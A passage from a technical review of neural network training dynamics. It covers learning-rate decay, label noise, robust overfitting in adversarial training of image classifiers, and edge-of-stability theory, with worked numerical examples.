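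Wei, Ren and Du (2023), in *On the Synergy Between Label Noise and Learning Rate Annealing*, combined this idea with the order of learning. They gave the first proofs that, for certain data distributions, a neural network trained with minibatches generalises well with both label noise and a decaying learning rate, and worse if either is removed. Like the theorem of Li, Wei and Ma, their result shows that such distributions exist but leaves open whether natural images are like them.

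### When to cut and how high to start

You et al. concluded from their explanation that once a network has learned everything it can at one learning rate, further training at that rate wastes time. They wrote a procedure that cuts the rate as soon as the training loss levels off. On ImageNet, it shortened the training of a ResNet-50 from 90 epochs to 81 and reached 75.91% accuracy, against 75.80% for the usual schedule.

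Later experiments with much longer runs contradict this. Ren, Ma and Ying (2024), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefits of Late Learning Rate Decay*, trained a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. From epoch 200 onwards, they branched off runs that continued for another 1,000 epochs at 0.01. The training loss at 0.1 stabilised after roughly 500 epochs. After that, the timing of the cut hardly affected the subsequent training loss, but later cuts led to a lower final test loss.

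Ren and colleagues plotted the training and test losses along the two directions that accounted for 78% of the variation in the weights. The training loss had a long valley of near-zero values, while the test loss had a single low point. The run at the high rate moved along the valley towards that point, with little change in how well it fit the training images.

Their mathematical model reproduces the valley. It predicts y from x by

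y = ‖w‖^γ · (w · x)

where w is the vector of weights and γ stands for the depth of the network. At γ = 0 this is ordinary linear regression, and the valley is equally steep everywhere. At larger γ, long weight vectors lie in steeper parts. Take γ = 1, ten training inputs of length 1 at right angles to each other, and more weights than examples. If the shortest weight vector that fits all ten examples has length 1, the curvatures there add up to 1.3. For a fitting vector twice as long, they add up to about 4.1.

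In this model, the weights first fall into the valley. Noise then pushes them slowly along the valley towards flatter parts, until they approach the shortest solution that fits the data. Finally, the cut in the learning rate lets them drop to the valley floor. Under some assumptions, the shortest solution generalises nearly as well as possible.

The slow phase explains why the cut ends the improvement. In the equations, the movement along the valley per step is proportional to the square of the learning rate, η. Cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 makes this movement 100 times slower, so 1,000 epochs at 0.01 would move the weights about as far as 10 epochs at 0.1. The analysis treats training as continuous in time and assumes that the noise comes from random perturbations of otherwise correct labels, so it doesn't cover a training set with fixed wrong labels. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results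 also differ in dataset, network and length of training, so they don't show at what point waiting starts to help.

In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) studied how high the initial learning rate should be. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at many constant rates, holding the length of its weights fixed so that the effective learning rate could not drift. Training converged to a minimum at low rates, the loss fluctuated around some level at medium rates, and accuracy was no better than guessing at the highest rates. They then either switched to a low rate or averaged the weights of successive epochs.

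The best results came only from a narrow band of starting rates just above the point where training stops converging. After a start in this band, every low rate tested led to minima of the same high quality, and training error had no bump along the straight line between two such minima. Networks that started below the band could not reach the same accuracy. Starting well above it gave worse networks, which also varied with the rate that followed, though lowering the rate gradually through the best band recovered much of the lost quality. The main findings held with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, where the best starting rates reached about 95% test accuracy, no worse than a standard schedule.

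They also examined what the networks had learned, using an artificial task with 16 features, any one of which was enough to give the right answer. Networks trained at low rates used all the features a little and none reliably. Those trained in the best band of rates relied strongly on a few, and kept doing so after the switch to a low rate. This seems to conflict with the result of Lu and colleagues, in which a high rate made a network learn more of the available signals.

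For real images, Sadrtdinov and colleagues split each test image into uniform background colour, coarse shapes, medium-scale detail and fine detail, and measured accuracy on each part alone. Networks trained at low starting rates used the four parts about equally, relying slightly more on colour and coarse shapes. Networks trained at rates in the best band depended mainly on medium-scale detail, which earlier studies had linked to good generalisation. Colour and coarse shapes seem easier to fit, so the finding goes against the assumption that a high rate favours the easiest patterns. A high rate may instead favour the features most useful for the task, even when they are more complex.

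## Adversarial training and the loss of robustness after decay, 2020 to 2022

In ordinary training on correctly labelled images, cutting the learning rate usually raises test accuracy, and the accuracy stays up. In adversarial training, which prepares a network for deliberately altered images, the network resists attacks better just after the first cut, but its robustness then steadily declines, even when the labels are correct.

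### Training against an attack

Changes too faint for a person to notice can make a normally trained network misclassify an image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a minimax problem:

minimise over w the average over (x, y) of [ max ℓ(w, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δⱼ| ≤ ε ]

Here δ is a change to the image, δⱼ is the change to its j-th pixel value, and ε is the *radius*, the most that any pixel value may change. The inner maximisation looks for the change that raises the loss most, as an attacker would. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered images.

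The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, for pixel values rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1, so an original value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. Some experiments limit the overall length of δ (the square root of the sum of squared changes) instead of the change to each pixel.

Finding the exact inner maximum is impractical, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. The attack starts from a random change within the radius. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights fixed, and updates the change:

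δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(w, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε)

The sign of the gradient shows only whether raising a pixel value would raise or lower the loss. Each step moves every value by the same amount α in the direction that raises the loss, then clips any value that has left the allowed range. With α = 2/255, a pixel value that starts 3/255 above its original and keeps a positive gradient moves to 5/255 above, then 7/255, then stops at the limit of 8/255. Training with a ten-step attack takes eleven gradient computations per weight update instead of one.

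The weight update uses the gradient at the altered image. For smooth losses, Danskin's theorem guarantees that this gradient gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. Networks with rectified units don't meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case training loss still fell consistently. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained wide ResNet classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% after a 20-step attack. With normal training, the same architecture classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly.

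### Robust error after the first cut

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 in this way for 200 epochs. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, robust test error (the error rate on attacked test images) reached 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end, while robust training error kept falling. Rice and colleagues called this *robust overfitting*, and found it on every dataset they tried:

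| Dataset | Radius | Best robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The final figures average the last five epochs. Under attacks that limited the overall length of the change, error rose less on the three small datasets (by 1.2 points on SVHN, 2.7 on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on CIFAR-100) and more on ImageNet, from 63.0% to 94.8%. The ImageNet runs continued training published networks at low learning rates, and their error fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch.

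Ordinary test error can hide a loss of robustness. In the CIFAR-10 run, error on unaltered images fell slightly, from 13.9% at the most robust epoch to 13.4% at the end, while robustness declined. Larger networks also lost robustness. Doubling the width lowered the best robust error to 41.8% and the final robust error to 48.8%, leaving a gap of seven points.

Robust error can begin rising before the learning rate is cut, as it did on SVHN, where the starting rate was 0.01. Rice and colleagues suggested that this rate was already below the level at which overfitting begins. Tanaka and colleagues found something similar in their experiments with wrong labels, where a low constant rate was enough for memorisation.

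### Smoother schedules

Rice and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate gradually did not prevent robust overfitting. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four gradual schedules: a cosine decay, a linear decay from 0.1 to 0.01 over 50 epochs, a cyclic schedule that rose to 0.2 and fell back to zero, and a 500-epoch schedule that lowered the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs. All four also had a worse best robust error than the step schedule, because robust error improved only slightly under gradual decay, without the brief, steep improvement that follows a sharp cut. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), which attributes robust overfitting to an imbalance between the two sides of the minimax problem, also reports severe overfitting under cosine and linear decay.

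Rice and colleagues then varied the step schedule one setting at a time. The standard schedule, which cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100, had a best robust error of 46.7%.

| Setting changed | Values tried | Best robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch of the cut | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 47.4%, 47.3%, 46.9%, 47.3% |
| Rate before the cut | 0.06, 0.08, 0.3, 0.5 | 47.4%, 46.7%, 48.7%, 51.0% |
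| Rate after the cut | 0.006, 0.008, 0.03, 0.05 | 46.0%, 46.1%, 47.8%, 49.3% |

A deeper cut in the learning rate gave a slightly better peak, and only halving the rate gave a much worse one. Robust overfitting followed in every case. Cutting the rate earlier does not solve the problem. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), networks with weak weight decay overfitted sooner than usual. Moving their first cut from epoch 100 to epoch 40, just before the overfitting began, gave the same accuracy on unaltered images as using stronger weight decay, but worse robustness.

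### Why a cut first helps and then harms

*How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) explains the dip and the rise with a single quantity. Its upper bound on robust test error contains the term

½ · Σ λᵢ · vᵢ

where λᵢ is the curvature of the adversarial loss along direction i and vᵢ is the variance of the weights in that direction. The variance comes from gradient noise, as in the noise-floor calculation, so it depends on the learning rate.

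Suppose one direction has curvature 10 and variance 0.01, so it contributes half their product, 0.05. Cutting the learning rate tenfold shrinks the variance to about 0.001 almost at once, while the curvature hardly changes, so the contribution falls to 0.005. Further training at the low rate lowers the adversarial training loss by moving the weights into regions of higher curvature that they couldn't reach at the high rate. If the curvature rises to 150 and the variance stays at 0.001, the contribution becomes 0.075, more than before the cut.

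This matches the shape of the curves and explains why a deeper cut gives a better peak. But a bound can rise without the error rising, and the argument does not explain why curvature grows. It also does not identify which features of the training images the network fits in the sharp regions, or explain why fitting them hurts performance on new images.

### Early stopping and the newer training methods

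Since the best network appears just after the first learning-rate cut, the simplest remedy is to stop there. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them after each epoch and kept the weights with the lowest robust error on them. The selected ResNet-18 had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when the epoch was chosen using the test set. The held-out images were enough to find the right epoch because robustness falls on them and on the test set together.

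Early stopping also changed the ranking of training methods and accounted for much of their apparent progress. TRADES, then a leading alternative to plain adversarial training, minimises the sum of the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the unaltered and altered versions. Its published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 came from a network saved soon after the first learning-rate cut. With the same architecture and attack, plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3%. Under a slightly stronger attack, the figures were 45.0% for TRADES and 43.2% for plain training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

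Other standard defences against overfitting did no better on their own. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image, finished with an error of 48.8%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, finished with 49.1%. The only method that clearly beat early stopping alone combined it with 500,000 extra images labelled by a normally trained classifier, which brought the error down to 40.2%.

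Stopping early also ends training before the network has learned all it could. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, noted that a ResNet-18 stopped near epoch 100 resisted attacks on only about 60% of its training images, roughly 20 percentage points fewer than at epoch 200. Researchers therefore looked for the cause of the later loss of robustness, hoping to train for longer.

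### Labels that no longer fit the altered image

In adversarial training, an altered photograph of a cat keeps the label "cat" with full certainty. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argued in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that this amounts to label noise. The attack moves the image towards other classes, so the correct probability of "cat" might fall from 100% to 90%. If 100 such images all keep the label "cat", then statistically about ten of the labels are wrong. Because the attack alters every image, even small shifts add up to a lot of noise.

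Their theorem gives a lower bound on the share of wrong labels:

(ε/2) · (1 − q) · m/L − (ε²/4) · M − (a term that shrinks as the dataset grows)

where q is the average probability that an unaltered image's listed label is correct, L limits how fast the true-class probability can change with the image, and m and M are the smallest and largest curvatures of that probability. At small radii the bound grows with ε, and it shrinks as the images become clearer. This agrees with earlier reports that robust overfitting disappears at small radii and on high-quality data. But for easily recognised images q is close to 1, which makes the bound zero or negative, so the theorem guarantees little about most of CIFAR-10.

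Dong, Liu and Shang's experiments are more persuasive. They altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on these fixed images in the ordinary way. The new network clearly overfitted when the alterations had a radius of 16/255. Networks trained on the unaltered images or on images with random Gaussian noise did not, even when the noise had a radius of 80/255. So the adversarially altered images cause overfitting even when the attack does not adapt during training.

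They also trained wide ResNets at a fixed learning rate for far longer than usual. For a large network, robust test error fell, rose and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs. Standard training on wrong labels can produce the same pattern, known as *epoch-wise double descent*. Rice and colleagues had treated robust overfitting and double descent as separate phenomena, but their longest run was 500 epochs.

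The proposed remedy replaces the labels. A network that has already been adversarially trained predicts class probabilities for each altered image, and the new label combines 80% of the slightly softened prediction with 20% of the original label. If an image is labelled "cat" and the softened prediction gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, the new label gives it 0.68. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the best and final robust accuracy shrank from 5.93 points to 0.25.

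The argument requires only that full certainty is the wrong target for a network that must classify everything within the radius alike. The label can be correct in the everyday sense, since a person would still call the altered photograph a cat. Wrong labels also damage robustness. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), networks that fitted mislabelled images became much easier to attack, while their error on unaltered images grew far more slowly.

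### Random labels and hard examples

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, repeated the random-label test of Zhang and colleagues with adversarial training. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained a wide ResNet against a ten-step attack with a radius of 8/255. To fit a random label, the network must give that label to every image within that radius of the training image, which takes a much more complicated decision boundary than fitting that image alone.

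Plain adversarial training converged at a radius of 1/255, but not at 2/255 or above. Bigger networks, other optimisers, and different learning rates and schedules did not help. TRADES fitted 99.55% of the attacked training images when trained without data augmentation or weight decay, though its accuracy on attacked test images was 0.15%. The networks therefore had the capacity to memorise, and plain adversarial training failed because of the training method.

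Dong, Xu and colleagues traced plain adversarial training's failure to fit random labels to unstable gradients. The gradients of an ordinary loss are nearly equal at two nearby settings of the weights. The attack can choose a different altered image at each setting, so the gradients of the worst-case loss can differ by up to 2εK more, however close the settings are. Here ε is the limit on how much the attack can change an image, and K measures how strongly a change in the image changes the gradient. TRADES avoids much of this instability at first because its loss on unaltered images dominates early training. In its first 25 epochs, accuracy on unaltered training images rose while robust accuracy did not. When Dong, Xu and colleagues started plain adversarial training on unaltered images and gradually shifted the loss to altered ones, it also fitted the random labels.

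They then applied the idea of memorisation to correctly labelled data. Some images lie close to the boundary between classes, and the worst-case versions of these images should not be given a confident label. In their account, the network learns the easier images while the learning rate is high, and after the rate is cut it memorises full-certainty labels for the hard ones, which lowers robustness on new images.

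They offered two pieces of evidence. First, robust overfitting disappeared at small radii, where confident labels are more appropriate. Second, two networks trained from different random starting weights found the same images hard, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between their losses. For a random pair of images, the networks agreed about 92% of the time on which was harder. The correlation was 0.78 between two different architectures. This shows that difficulty is mostly a property of the data, but not that the labels of hard images cause the overfitting. The result at small radii doesn't establish that either, because a smaller radius also makes the whole task easier.

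Their remedy discourages confident predictions on hard images. For each image, the method keeps a running average p of the network's predictions, made up of 90% of the old average and 10% of the new prediction, and adds the penalty

w · ‖f(x′) − p‖²

to the loss, where f(x′) is the prediction on the altered image and w grows to 30 during training. An image that the network has never classified with confidence therefore keeps a cautious target after the learning rate falls. Liu and colleagues' early-learning regularisation uses a similar average against ordinary wrong labels. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, final accuracy against a ten-step attack rose from 44.92% to 54.83%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 84.82% to 82.79%. Training on only the images that looked correctly labelled helped less, probably because it discards data.

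### Sharper minima

The third explanation concerns the shape of the loss surface. Wu, Xia and Wang moved a network's weights along random directions and measured the adversarial loss, generating new attacks on the images at each step. Earlier studies had found no pattern, but they had reused old altered images, which underestimated the loss. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the surface stayed flat until the network was most robust, at epoch 103, three epochs after the first learning-rate cut. It then grew sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened. At epoch 200 the network resisted attacks on 84% of training images and 43% of test images.

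Their remedy, adversarial weight perturbation, perturbs the weights as well as the images. Before each update, the method moves the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the adversarial loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. In each layer, the move is at most about 0.5% to 1% of the norm of the weights. Random moves of the same size had almost no effect. The method makes training take about 8% longer.

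Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, tested the link between flatness and robust generalisation across many training methods. They measured how much the robust loss on test images rises when random changes move each layer's weights by up to half their length. Scaling the changes to the size of the weights answers Dinh and colleagues' objection about rescaled networks. Rescaling one of their own networks moved its largest Hessian eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505 in one case and 7,936 in another, with no effect on robustness, and the eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness across networks. Their own measure had a correlation of 0.85 with robust test loss, while a worst-case version, closer to what Wu, Xia and Wang's method optimises, had a correlation of 0.54.

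Within a single run, the minimum became sharper as robust overfitting set in, so early stopping selected a flatter point. Simple regularisers worked in a similar way. Strong weight decay delayed overfitting, and randomly changing some labels during training cut the final robust test error from 62.8% to 56.2%. The changing labels probably work like Huang and colleagues' fresh flips, so this result does not contradict the claim that wrong labels cause robust overfitting.

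The remedies suggested by the three explanations had similar effects on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Robust accuracy is lower under AutoAttack than under PGD because AutoAttack combines four strong attacks.

| Remedy | Attack | Plain training, best and final accuracy | With the remedy, best and final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softer labels (Dong, Liu and Shang) | AutoAttack | 47.35%, 41.42% | 49.05%, 48.80% |
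| Running average of predictions (Dong, Xu and colleagues) | AutoAttack | 47.74%, 41.84% | 50.59%, 49.62% |
| Weight perturbation (Wu, Xia and Wang) | PGD, 20 steps | 52.79%, 44.44% | 55.39%, 54.73% |

Each method raised the best accuracy by two to three points and removed most of the later decline. Anything that keeps the network from fitting its altered training images too closely seems to help, so a remedy's success is weak evidence for the explanation behind it. The explanations are also compatible, because a network may have to move to a sharper region to memorise uncertain labels.

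### Sudden collapse in single-step training

A different failure has a similar name. To save time, some researchers replace PGD with the *fast gradient sign method*, which takes a single step of size ε. This step is the best attack only if the loss is linear across the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues found that at large radii a network could overfit to these single-step images and have no resistance to PGD. For example, if a pixel may change by up to 8 units and the attack always changes it by the full 8, the network can lower its loss at +8 and −8 but leave it high at +4.

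This *catastrophic overfitting* is a failure to solve the inner problem, and a stronger attack reveals it even on the training images, where robustness has also vanished. In robust overfitting, the network keeps improving against the attack on the training images, but the same attack defeats it on new ones.

Rice and colleagues separated collapse from robust overfitting in experiments with single-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With an attack step size of 10/255 and the usual 200-epoch schedule, training eventually collapsed. A step size of 7/255 prevented the collapse, but robust test error, measured with PGD, still rose from 53.7% at its best to 59.8%. A 50-epoch cyclic schedule with a peak learning rate of 0.2 ended at 53.2% without the late rise. Fewer epochs left the network undertrained, and more epochs brought back robust overfitting.

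## How the step size limits sharp fits, 2018 to 2026

After a cut in the learning rate, adversarially trained networks moved into regions of higher curvature. One explanation, from a line of work that began in 2018, is that the learning rate limits sharpness, training increases sharpness to that limit, and cutting the rate raises the limit. For simple networks, theorists have used this limit to derive another on how sharply a network's output can bend around a single training point. The limit on sharpness may therefore explain why high learning rates hold back memorisation.

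### Stable minima

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with learning rate η diverges along any direction whose curvature exceeds 2/η. Close to a minimum, a network's loss is nearly quadratic, so the same limit determines whether gradient descent can settle there. A minimum with sharpness (maximum curvature) 50 is stable at a learning rate of 0.01 but not at 0.1.

Researchers call this property *minima stability*. As Cohen and colleagues recount, Lei Wu, Chao Ma and Weinan E suggested in 2018 that it might act as hidden regularisation. They also noticed that full-batch runs ended at minima with sharpness close to 2/η, although stability only requires it to be at most 2/η.

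### Sharpness climbs to the threshold

Cohen and colleagues explained the coincidence with experiments. They trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent and a squared-error loss. At a learning rate of 2/600, low enough that sharpness never reached the threshold, sharpness rose throughout training except for a brief dip at the start. They called this *progressive sharpening*.

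At a learning rate of 0.01, sharpness rose to the threshold of 200, and the weights began to jump back and forth along the steepest direction, a little farther each time. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. It then resumed falling, though unevenly, while sharpness stayed at or just above 200.

Without the threshold, sharpness would rise much higher. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 in extremely small steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping it below the threshold throughout training would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a rate of 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps. For standard networks on this dataset, every practical rate led to the edge of stability.

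They also trained the small network at a learning rate of 0.01 until it reached the edge of stability, then lowered the rate to 2/300 (about 0.0067) at step 6,000. Sharpness began to rise at once and stopped only at the new threshold of 300. This would explain why curvature also grows after a rate cut in adversarial training, but those networks were trained with minibatches and a changing attack, so the match is only qualitative.

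Cohen and colleagues did not know why sharpness tends to rise. The rise was smaller in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness dropped at the end of training as the predictions became confident.

### Why training does not diverge

On a true quadratic, crossing the threshold would be fatal. A network survives because its loss surface changes shape from place to place. Picture a valley with the loss

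L = ½ · S(z) · x²

where x is the distance from the valley floor, z is the position along the valley, and S(z) is the curvature of the walls at that position. The slope along the valley is ½ · S′(z) · x², which is zero on the floor and grows with the square of the distance from it. Weights that jump from wall to wall therefore also drift along the valley towards the part where it is wider.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that the same thing happens for a broad class of losses. Write y for the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/η, and x for the displacement along the steepest direction. Their simplified equations are

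xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ) · xₜ,  yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(α − ½βxₜ²)

where α measures how fast ordinary descent raises sharpness, and β is the squared length of the gradient of sharpness. With η = 0.01, α = 50 and β = 10,000, the cycle has four stages:

| Stage | Sharpness relative to the threshold of 200 | Size of the jump | Change in sharpness per step | Size of the next jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | 10 below | 0.01 | +0.495 | 0.009 |
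| Growing jumps | 10 above | 0.01 | +0.495 | 0.011 |
| Correction | 10 above | 0.2 | −1.5 | 0.22 |
| Return to stability | 10 below | 0.2 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

Sharpness rises when the jumps are small and falls when they are large. The two effects balance at a jump of √(2α/β), here 0.1. Training keeps making progress in all the other directions. Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the weights stay close to the path of a procedure that minimises the loss while keeping sharpness at or below 2/η. Their analysis assumes that sharpening continues and that only one direction has reached the threshold.

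*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) approximates an optimiser's oscillating path with a smooth average path. This accurately predicted long training runs of small networks. The approximation is less accurate at large learning rates and with cross-entropy loss, and it may fail for ReLU networks.

### Minibatches and adaptive optimisers

Most networks train on minibatches, where sharpness usually stays below 2/η. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found that a different quantity, *batch sharpness*, reaches this threshold. Batch sharpness is the curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's gradient, averaged over minibatches with more weight on those with larger gradients.

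Suppose a model has one weight, and the loss has a curvature of 50 on half of the minibatches and 150 on the other half. The full loss then has a curvature of 100. Gradients are three times as long on the steeper batches, and batch sharpness weights each batch by its squared gradient length, so the steeper batches count nine times as much. The batch sharpness is therefore (50 + 9 × 150)/10 = 140, and it can reach 2/η while the sharpness of the full loss is still well below that threshold.

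In experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there regardless of batch size, while full-batch sharpness settled lower with smaller batches. The difference was small in one run in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), where the threshold was 200 and full-batch sharpness settled at about 208 under gradient descent and about 200 under SGD with batches of 100. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) extends the finding to SGD with momentum, where the regime depends on the batch size.

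Minibatch training therefore involves two kinds of oscillation. Gradient noise alone keeps the weights moving, even in a flat region, which produces the noise floor. The weights can also overshoot because the curvature is too high for the step size. Andreyev and Beneventano told the two apart by raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch in the middle of a run. The oscillations grew a little and settled again if noise was the only cause, but the loss shot up before recovering if batch sharpness had already reached 2/η. Cutting the learning rate lowers the noise floor and raises the limit on curvature.

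The limit is weaker with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. The limit therefore applies to the curvature divided by this scale. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* that this rescaled sharpness settled at 38/η in full-batch training with the usual momentum setting, which is 38,000 at a learning rate of 0.001. For a weight with a scale of 0.1, the limit on ordinary curvature would then be 3,800, and it would double if the weight's gradients grew enough to double its scale.

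Adam kept moving into sharper regions that ordinary gradient descent could not enter, especially at small step sizes. In an earlier experiment cited in the 2022 paper, a VGG network was 40 times as sharp after training with an adaptive optimiser as after training with SGD. Adam's movement into sharper regions may be one reason why Baygorrea and Gomes's perceptrons memorised nearly all their wrong labels when trained with Adam at a constant learning rate, but those runs do not isolate the cause.

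### A limit on bends in one dimension

An upper limit on sharpness affects memorisation only if it restricts the functions a network can represent. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* that it does for two-layer ReLU networks with a single numeric input, a squared-error loss and noisy labels.

The output of such a network is a line with bends. Each unit is active on one side of its threshold and adds one bend there, where the slope of the output changes. Adding up the sizes of all the slope changes measures how wiggly the function is. A straight line scores zero, and a zigzag through noisy labels scores very high. Qiao and colleagues multiply each slope change by a weighting g(x) that depends on where the bend lies among the training inputs. Their theorem for a solution at or below the edge of stability is

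Σ |slope change| · g(x) ≤ 1/η − ½ + x_max · √(2L)

where the sum runs over the bends, the inputs lie between −x_max and x_max, and L is the training loss. The quantity √(2L) is the typical size of the network's errors on the training labels. The number of units does not appear, so the limit holds for networks of any width.

The proof uses the fact that when a unit makes a large change in slope, small changes in its weights have a large effect on the output wherever it is active. If the unit is active on many training inputs, the training loss is sharp. Qiao and colleagues use an earlier result that, for a network that fits every label exactly, sharpness is at least 1 plus twice the weighted sum. Since stability requires sharpness to be at most 2/η, the weighted sum can be at most 1/η − ½. The last term in the theorem covers networks that do not fit every label exactly.

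The weighting g(x) is the smaller of two numbers, one for each side of the bend. For the right-hand side, it is

(share of inputs above x)² · (their average distance from x) · √(1 + (their average value)²)

and the left-hand side works the same way. It is largest in the middle of the data and falls towards zero at the ends.

Suppose a training set has 201 inputs spaced 0.01 apart from −1 to 1, and every label is 0 except the one at x = 0, which is wrongly 1. To fit them all, the output must climb from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.01 and drop back over the next 0.01. The slope goes from 0 to 100, then to −100, then back to 0. The sizes of these changes are 100, 200 and 100, which add up to 400.

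At x = 0, 100 of the 201 inputs lie on each side, at an average distance of 0.505, so g is 0.4975² × 0.505 × 1.12, or about 0.140. At the two neighbouring bends it is about 0.136. The weighted sum is therefore 200 × 0.140 + 200 × 0.136, or about 55. At a rate of 0.1 the limit is 9.5, so gradient descent cannot settle on this spike. At 0.001 the limit is 999.5, and the spike is well within it. The limit equals the weighted sum at a rate of about 0.018, so an ordinary tenfold cut from 0.1 to 0.01 would bring the spike within the limit.

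The position of the wrong label matters a great deal, and so does the number of wrong labels:

| Function that fits every label | Weighted sum | Limit 9.5 (η = 0.1) | Limit 99.5 (η = 0.01) | Limit 999.5 (η = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label off by 1 at x = 0 | 55 | ruled out | possible | possible |
| One label off by 1 at x = 0.9 | 0.08 | possible | possible | possible |
| Random errors with standard deviation 0.5 on all 201 labels | about 700 | ruled out | ruled out | possible |

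The limits in the table leave out the term x_max · √(2L), which is zero here because a function that fits every label has zero loss. For a network that fits the spike but typically misses the other labels by 0.5, the term would add only 0.5. Qiao and colleagues also state the limit in terms of the noise in the labels, but those versions are less suitable for exact arithmetic because their extra terms hide constants and logarithms.

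At a learning rate of 0.1, the network can still fit the wrong label at x = 0, but only slightly. A spike of the same shape but 0.17 high has a weighted sum of about 9.5.

When every label is noisy, the weighted sum of slope changes grows with the square of the number of inputs, because doubling the inputs in a fixed range doubles the number of slope changes and, by halving the spacing, also doubles the size of each. Qiao and colleagues proved that gradient descent cannot settle on a function that fits all n noisy labels unless the learning rate is of order 1/n² or smaller. They also proved that stable solutions generalise in the interior of the data. If a stable solution also fits the training labels at least as well as the true function does, its error in the interior shrinks at nearly the best possible rate as n grows.

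The experiments used 30 noisy points from a tent-shaped function and a network with 100 units. At a learning rate of 0.4, gradient descent found a smooth function with few bends, and at 0.01 it fitted the noise. As the rate increased between these values, error against the true function fell, then rose once the learned function became too simple to match the tent.

The theorem is also compatible with Dinh and colleagues' objection in the dispute over flat minima, that rescaling the weights can make the minimum of a smooth function arbitrarily sharp. The theorem shows that no choice of weights gives a flat minimum for a function with a spike in the middle of the data. Researchers have since applied the same argument to diffusion models.

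### Flat minima with confident wrong answers

The result depends on the squared-error loss, but classifiers usually train with cross-entropy. Qiao and Wang (2025) showed in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* that the protection can vanish with the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy. The curvature of this loss with respect to the network's score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the listed label. It falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999.

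The loss is almost flat around a network that fits a wrong label with near certainty. Qiao and Wang constructed networks that fit any set of labels on evenly spaced inputs. As the networks' scores grow, sharpness falls towards zero, so these solutions are stable at any learning rate, but they did not show that gradient descent reaches such solutions. If a flat solution's predictions stay uncertain, flatness still limits how much its function can bend, and in Qiao and Wang's simulations high learning rates still gave simpler functions. A high rate may keep a classifier from becoming certain of a wrong label, but once the network is certain, the rate no longer restricts it.

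### More input dimensions and neural shattering

When the input is a single number, a unit that bends the output in the middle of the data is active on about half of the training set. When the input consists of many numbers, a unit's threshold is a flat surface that can cut off a small corner containing few training points. Such a unit can have large weights without adding much to the average curvature.

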